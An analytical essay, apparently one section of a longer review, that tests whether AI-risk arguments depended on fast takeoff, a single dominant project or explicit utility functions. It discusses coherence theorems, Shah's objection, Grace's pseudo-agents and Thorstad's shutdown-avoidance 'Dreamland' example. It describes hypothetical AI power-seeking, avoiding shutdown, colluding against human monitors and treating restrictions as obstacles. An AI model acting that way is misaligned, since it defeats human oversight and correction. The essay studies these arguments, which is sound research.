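Fast takeoff was not essential to the claim that misaligned AI is a serious problem. Yudkowsky's 2016 list makes that claim without assuming a fast takeoff, and the thread from the early 2010s defends the same idea more explicitly. The classic published case that catastrophe is *likely* did need a takeoff of less than about a decade, as the deletion test on Bostrom's book suggested and Habryka more or less agreed. The argument that disaster would be almost certain even in a takeoff of several decades is new, and nobody seems to have made it in detail before the contrary evidence appeared.

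A discontinuity in capability was never essential, because steady progress can be fast enough to leave people very little time. Critics who insist on a discontinuity are usually objecting to the assumption that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to the first system that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky openly argued for that assumption in 2021 with his point about concealment. He still holds it, so he hasn't rescued his case by later declaring it inessential. Collier's revised objection, which asks for a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems, correctly targets this assumption.

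The premise of a single leading project is the easiest of the three to drop, and the one the evidence has weakened most. In 2025 Google and OpenAI solved the same five Olympiad problems and got the same score, which would be surprising if one team were about to leave the others behind. Yudkowsky and Soares now say it is a hard call whether one AI will dominate, although Harms thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is still that one will. If there are many AIs, though, people might use some of them to watch the others, so proponents need a reason to think the AIs would sooner act together against people than expose one another. The book's picture of thousands of AIs waiting for the same day assumes they would act together.

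The charge of ad hoc rescue also comes out differently for each person, because they had relied on different things and disowned different things.

| Claimant | What the dated texts show | Verdict on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | He stated a modest case without speed in 2016, predicted abruptness in 2021, and told Collier in 2025 that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff | Fails for the modest case; stands for near-certain doom until he sets out the slow version |
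| Soares | In 2022 he called self-improvement optional, gave reasons, and kept a rapid and abrupt takeoff | Mostly fails, though he understates how central self-improvement was to MIRI's plans |
| Habryka | In 2022 he denied that fast takeoff was necessary, then accepted one week to ten years as a core premise | Fails, because he conceded the point within the same exchange |
| Harms | In 2025 he said that slow progress would probably still end in catastrophe, and his 2016 novel has several AIs taking off in parallel | Fails unless someone finds an earlier text in which he relied on speed |
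| MIRI, in *The Problem* | In 2025 it still expected a quick move from human level to superintelligence | Doesn't apply, since it kept the premise |

The verdict on Yudkowsky is split because his 2025 remark to Collier is so short. He didn't specify whether "fast" means days or a decade, or whether the arguments he has in mind are for a serious risk or for near-certain extinction. If he meant a decade of smooth progress, his defenders can cite the 2016 list for the risk and Harms for a sketch of the rest, but they can't cite anything he published before 2020 that explains why people with twenty years of experience with nearly superhuman AIs would still almost certainly fail.

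## Whether explicit utility functions were ever essential, by the dated record

Proponents who say that the AI risk case never depended on explicit utility functions may mean that it never required engineers to write a goal into a machine as a formula, or that it never required AIs to behave like expected-utility maximisers. Texts from before large language models mostly support the claim about formulas. The claim about behaviour is harder to defend, because several of those texts gave maximising behaviour as the reason to expect danger.

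### How a coherence argument works

The standard example is a money pump, like the trader who collects pennies from someone with circular tastes in fruit. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky uses pizza. Someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, makes the other two swaps free of charge, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. No set of scores fits these preferences, because it would need

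$$U(\text{onion}) > U(\text{pineapple}) > U(\text{mushroom}) > U(\text{onion}).$$

The essay makes a similar argument about risk, using a version of the economist Maurice Allais's famous experiment. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of \$5 million to a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that

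$$U(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{m}),$$

while the second means that $0.45\,U(5\text{m}) > 0.5\,U(1\text{m})$. Doubling both sides gives $0.9\,U(5\text{m}) > U(1\text{m})$, which contradicts the first. A trader can exploit this too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get to play at all. Before the toss you pay a penny to switch to the \$5 million gamble, and if you win the toss you pay another penny to switch back.

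Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that these examples are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". The philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued in a post, *There are no coherence theorems*, that none does. People can avoid exploitation even if their preferences don't fit a utility function. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and still can't if the Paris job pays a euro less. No scores fit these preferences, because if Paris and Rome scored the same, the pay cut would make Rome better. A trader might get them to swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for the worse Paris job, but they can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility as less straightforward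 than simple versions of the argument assume.

### What the early texts needed

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the most literal prediction in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", arguing that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". He meant this to hold for sufficiently advanced systems of any design, even if their engineers never wrote in a utility function. One of his reasons is the same kind of money pump. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells his example, in which someone wastes money on taxi rides between three cities.

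Other parts of his argument need much less. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro considers giving an AI a revulsion against changing its own code. He thinks the AI would treat this as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a proxy to make the changes. That requires a system that pursues goals by working around obstacles, but not one with an explicit utility function.

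In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI offered "a more formal account of Omohundro's basic AI drives". In their toy universe, an agent does not care what happens in one region, where the humans might be, but can burn the resources there to get more of what it wants elsewhere, and its best strategy is to do so. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises a utility function and that extra resources let it score strictly higher. It makes no assumption about how the agent stores its goals, so the utility function need not be written into the agent.

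Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is more explicit about this. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with \$100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his choices must look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, since otherwise he could move money around and save more people. Suppose he accepts every option below \$500,000 per life, rejects every option above \$600,000, and has none in between. A price of \$510,000 then fits his behaviour as well as one of \$590,000. Yudkowsky wrote that "we haven't proven that there's some specific dollar value in Robert's head".

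That is a clear disclaimer of the literal reading, though whether it came early depends on when the anomaly began. Neural networks trained on data took over AI research from about 2012, but many of the best-known systems of the following years still had a score that people had chosen, such as winning at Go. Language models are a cleaner counterexample. Their developers train them with a score that rewards predicting the next word, but it isn't a score for states of the world, and the finished model need not pursue it. If the anomaly began with language models, it dates from about 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and Yudkowsky's disclaimer came three years early. If it began in about 2012, the disclaimer came late, but Yudkowsky gave a reason for it that anyone can check.

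The same essay makes a stronger claim about behaviour. Near the end, Yudkowsky says that if people couldn't see an advanced machine intelligence running in circles, it would by default appear to have probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. He expects a utility function to describe the machine, but doesn't say that the machine must contain one.

### Shah's objection

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this description is empty, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Take whatever an agent does, and let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action. Define

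$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step and would score less if it behaved differently. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, but it does not try to take over the world.

This works because $U$ scores whole histories. If preferences can only be about snapshots of the world, the pizza eater has lost a penny for nothing, but so has anyone who pays to fly somewhere on holiday and back. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped its customers, who aren't worried because they wanted the trip. Once preferences can be about histories, though, the pizza eater may enjoy swapping slices. In Lakatos's terms, the statement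 that an AI will act as if it maximised some utility function then forbids nothing and has no empirical content.

Critics of Shah mostly accepted the logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah did not conclude that AI would be safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems because they are useful, and he later became more inclined to expect this as deep reinforcement learning looked more promising. He argued that anyone who expects AI to have dangerous goals needs to support that with facts about how people build AI, because mathematics alone is not enough.

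Shah also said that an *explicitly represented* utility function would probably lead to goal-directed behaviour, because it would have to be relatively simple. The twitching robot's function isn't simple in this way, since it amounts to a list of everything the robot would ever do. This matters for the deletion test because it means the literal premise supported part of the argument. If an AI contains a short formula for its goals, those goals are probably about the world, and power would probably help achieve them. If a utility function is only an observer's description, neither step follows, and a proponent needs another reason to think that the AI cares about outcomes.

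In a recent reply to Shah, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning grades results, so training will weed out strategies that run in circles, along with any strange preference for running in circles. The writer presents this as what the argument had always meant. Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts, that outcomes are what matter to the agent and that a highly competent agent of this kind is dangerous. According to this commenter, the earlier writings tended to assume the first part without arguing for it.

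The commenter seems to be right about the earlier writings, but the new premise is good. It implies that the more developers train a model on results, the more it should behave as if it cared about them, which helps identify the systems to worry about. It also applies better to recent models, which developers train heavily on tasks with checkable answers, than to GPT-3, which mainly learned to predict text.

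### Whether anyone held the strong version

The 2022 exchange over Garfinkel's post, in which Habryka defended Yudkowsky on takeoff speed, also covered coherence arguments. Garfinkel had criticised Yudkowsky for treating them as forceful. Habryka answered that they are among the central valid arguments for AI risk, that some people had misunderstood them, and that, "as far as I can tell", neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else at MIRI had argued for the misunderstood version. He said he had spent more than five hours on the question in discussions with Shah and Ngo. He agreed that the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is not enough to make a strong case, and said the real argument rests on competition and economic efficiency.

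There is good evidence that people believed the strong version, whoever was responsible. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of Grace's post, Grace (2021) and Shah tried to work out what they disagreed about. Shah said he used to hear an argument like this "pretty frequently":

1. People will build superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, and so will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
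3. Therefore people can model it as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Therefore it will pursue power and kill everyone.

Shah's construction breaks step 4, since the twitching robot also satisfies step 3. He said that a talk by Yudkowsky gives the impression that this sort of argument works. Yudkowsky does say in it that someone has programmed the AI with "objects of concern", which is where the assumption about goals enters, but Shah could see why listeners missed it. Thornley's post also quotes people making strong claims about the theorems, including one that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or "throws away resources".

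An older comment, in a LessWrong discussion of how arguments for AI risk had changed, describes the assumption neutrally. Its writer recalls that people once thought they could "minimally assume" that an AI would maximise a utility function, because the idea seemed likely to survive any change in how people built AI. The writer adds that many had rejected this or found it vacuous in the previous few years. The discussion mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, published as a report in 2019, so it probably dates from around 2020. Another participant replied that researchers may have had to work with utility functions before they could see what was wrong with assuming them.

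This comment is awkward for both sides. It contradicts anyone who says that utility maximisation was never a working assumption in the field. But the writer attributes the change partly to Shah's argument and the posts that followed it, not to any surprising behaviour by language models, and Shah published his argument two years before GPT-3. A flaw in the reasoning isn't an anomaly in Lakatos's sense, because no prediction had failed. It is more like a faulty lemma that a pupil finds in the teacher's proof, and the question is whether proponents then replaced the lemma openly.

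In the 2021 comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested that Shah rename his post "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something", which accurately states the missing premise. Grace distinguished *weakly* having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from *strongly* having goals, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. In her version of the argument, superintelligent machines will weakly have goals for other reasons, and anything that weakly has goals has a reason to make itself strongly have them. Shah agreed that this makes sense but said he didn't know how strong the effect is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

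Ngo was less satisfied. He compared expected utility to the health points in a video game, which relate to real health but would be a bad guide for someone designing an artificial liver. He said he couldn't call the claim that weak goals tend to become strong ones false, because he didn't know what it would mean for a real system to maximise expected utility, and he didn't think anyone else did. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first, even without a definition of damage. Both points seem fair. A utility function could summarise an AI's choices without showing what produces them, just as health points could help a doctor compare patients without showing how a liver works.

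So Habryka is probably right that MIRI's written arguments contain the missing premise, at least in the cases Shah examined. He is less convincing when he attributes the misunderstanding to readers. If careful researchers had to search for an assumption in the talk that introduced many people to the subject, the presentation was partly at fault.

### Grace's reconstruction

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case as she had heard it in many conversations. The first premise is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed", and it doesn't mention utility functions. She lists three reasons for the premise: goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and coherence arguments support it. So by 2022, someone could state the case fairly without including utility functions in the premises.

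Utility maximisation matters again for the next premise, that the AIs' goals will be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Grace points out that it is a kind of goal-directedness that supports this premise. In her example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be cubes. Both could be satisfied with red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the other's energy. A maximiser will act on every such reason, but a system with a looser kind of goal may not.

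Grace calls machines of the looser kind *pseudo-agents*. Perfect maximisation is too hard to compute, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent, including people, but some are much closer to maximisers than others. A simple thermostat is at one end of the range, and at the other is a system that pursues a room temperature of 68 degrees Fahrenheit so hard that it buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire. Grace thinks many useful systems could lie near the thermostat's end. A household robot might tidy the house reliably using a huge number of reflexes, such as raising its hands when it enters the kitchen, without ever looking for a strange new way to do it.

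She also doubts that incoherent systems always become coherent when they try. A system might prefer apples to bananas, rank bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes doesn't, so it decides that the two are equally good. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

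The economic argument, which Habryka called central, therefore has to show more than demand from companies for AIs that get things done. Grace argues that if maximisers are dangerous whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller disasters for their owners, who will prefer something tamer. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This seems right for ordinary work, but less so for competition between companies or armies, where the owner may want an unforeseen strategy.

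### Amodei, Mazeika and Thorstad

Language models have made the same dispute more concrete. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He said Anthropic's researchers had found the models to be far more psychologically complex, and that people who don't build AI underestimate how often tidy stories about it turn out wrong. He offered what he considered a more moderate version of the risk rather than dismissing it.

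One critic replied that Amodei had the wrong target. On this view, seeking power is useful for agents in general, as markets and warfare show, and an AI without that tendency won't be powerful enough to do what people want. The critic also claims that if somebody does build a powerful AI without it, somebody else can easily build a stronger one that has it. The claim that an AI without the tendency won't be powerful enough comes close to monster-barring, because the critic can use it to exclude any harmless AI as not yet powerful. The claim about rivals does imply a prediction, that AIs with tame motives will lose to AIs with ruthless ones in open competition.

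A more sympathetic commenter distinguished two kinds of programming agent. One searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned to do the things that produce good code. It could follow the argument for taking over the world and find no flaw in it, yet still not be motivated to act on it. The commenter thought that language models mostly resemble the second kind, but acknowledged that people do both, because habit alone isn't enough for something like getting to the Moon.

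Consistency, at least, can be measured. A system that chooses between every pair in a list of 100 outcomes makes 4,950 choices. If a utility function describes the system, 100 numbers, one for each outcome, must reproduce all of those choices. A system that chose at random would quickly fail this test, because about a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. In a cyclic triple, the system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse, and these are two of the eight possible patterns. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that the preferences of language models become more consistent as the models get larger. Someone who expects capable AIs to become more coherent would predict this result, and the study could have found the opposite.

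But the greater consistency of larger models' stated preferences is weak evidence that the models pursue anything. Larger models should also answer more consistently when asked which of two mountains is higher, and this doesn't mean they want high mountains. To support the risk argument, the utility function that fits a model's stated preferences would also have to predict what the model does when it has a task, tools and an opportunity to do something else.

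Thorstad doubts that AIs will be maximisers, but he argues that the case for AI risk would have a gap even if they were perfectly consistent. Agents have many goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case also needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many AIs would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

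Thorstad applies this to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that keeping more options open is better under most ways of assigning rewards. In a simplified case, an agent that cares only about the long run can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If rewards are random, the best of the three states is in the room two times out of three, so most such agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. With ten such states and the room's two, the best one is in Dreamland 10 times out of 12, or about 83 per cent of the time. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, or counting the possible rewards is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

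The twitching robot and Dreamland show the same weakness. The important question is which utility functions AIs are likely to end up with, and neither coherence nor the number of possible functions settles it.

### Clarification and retreat

"Never explicit" means something different for each of the claims that people have made about utility functions.

| Claim | What it rules out | What the record shows |
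|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the AI's goal in as a formula | Capable AIs whose builders specified no goal about the world | Language models contradict it, but Yudkowsky's 2017 argument didn't need it |
| Advanced AIs turn their own goals into utility functions | Advanced, self-improving AIs that leave their goals vague | Omohundro predicted it in 2008, and it remains untested for AIs that can redesign themselves |
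| An AI's behaviour maximises some function of whole histories | Nothing | Shah showed in 2018 that it is true of any agent |
| AIs that train on outcomes pursue them more and more consistently | AIs that train heavily on outcomes and stay erratic or rely on reflexes | Proponents stated it clearly only after 2018, and the evidence is still thin |

For Yudkowsky, "never explicit" clarifies his earlier position, at least on whether an AI needs a written utility function. He said in 2017 that consistent choices don't reveal a number in anyone's head, and his 2003 warning to Hibbard was about an AI that learned its values from examples. Critics misread his case when they say language models refuted it because nobody wrote a utility function into them. But Omohundro's paper predicted explicit functions, so "never explicit" is not true of the whole field.

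It is also a retreat, because the old conclusion was stronger. People once argued that rationality alone would make any superintelligence a dangerous maximiser. The surviving claim holds only if the AI cares about outcomes, and it gives a reason to expect this only for systems that people train or select for results. Shah's argument forced most of that change before language models could have, so the charge that proponents were escaping contrary evidence mostly fails. The charge that they lost an argument and didn't always say so is stronger, although it doesn't apply to Grace or Bensinger.

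The weaker claim still predicts that as developers train AIs on longer tasks and grade only the results, the AIs will contradict themselves less, and will more often reach results in ways their trainers hadn't thought of and treat restrictions as obstacles. If AIs become able to run large projects for months and still work like Grace's tidying robot, effective in familiar ways and uninterested in unfamiliar ones, that will be evidence against the claim. The claim doesn't yet predict that such AIs would accept the loss of everything else people value in order to succeed, which Thorstad says nobody has established.
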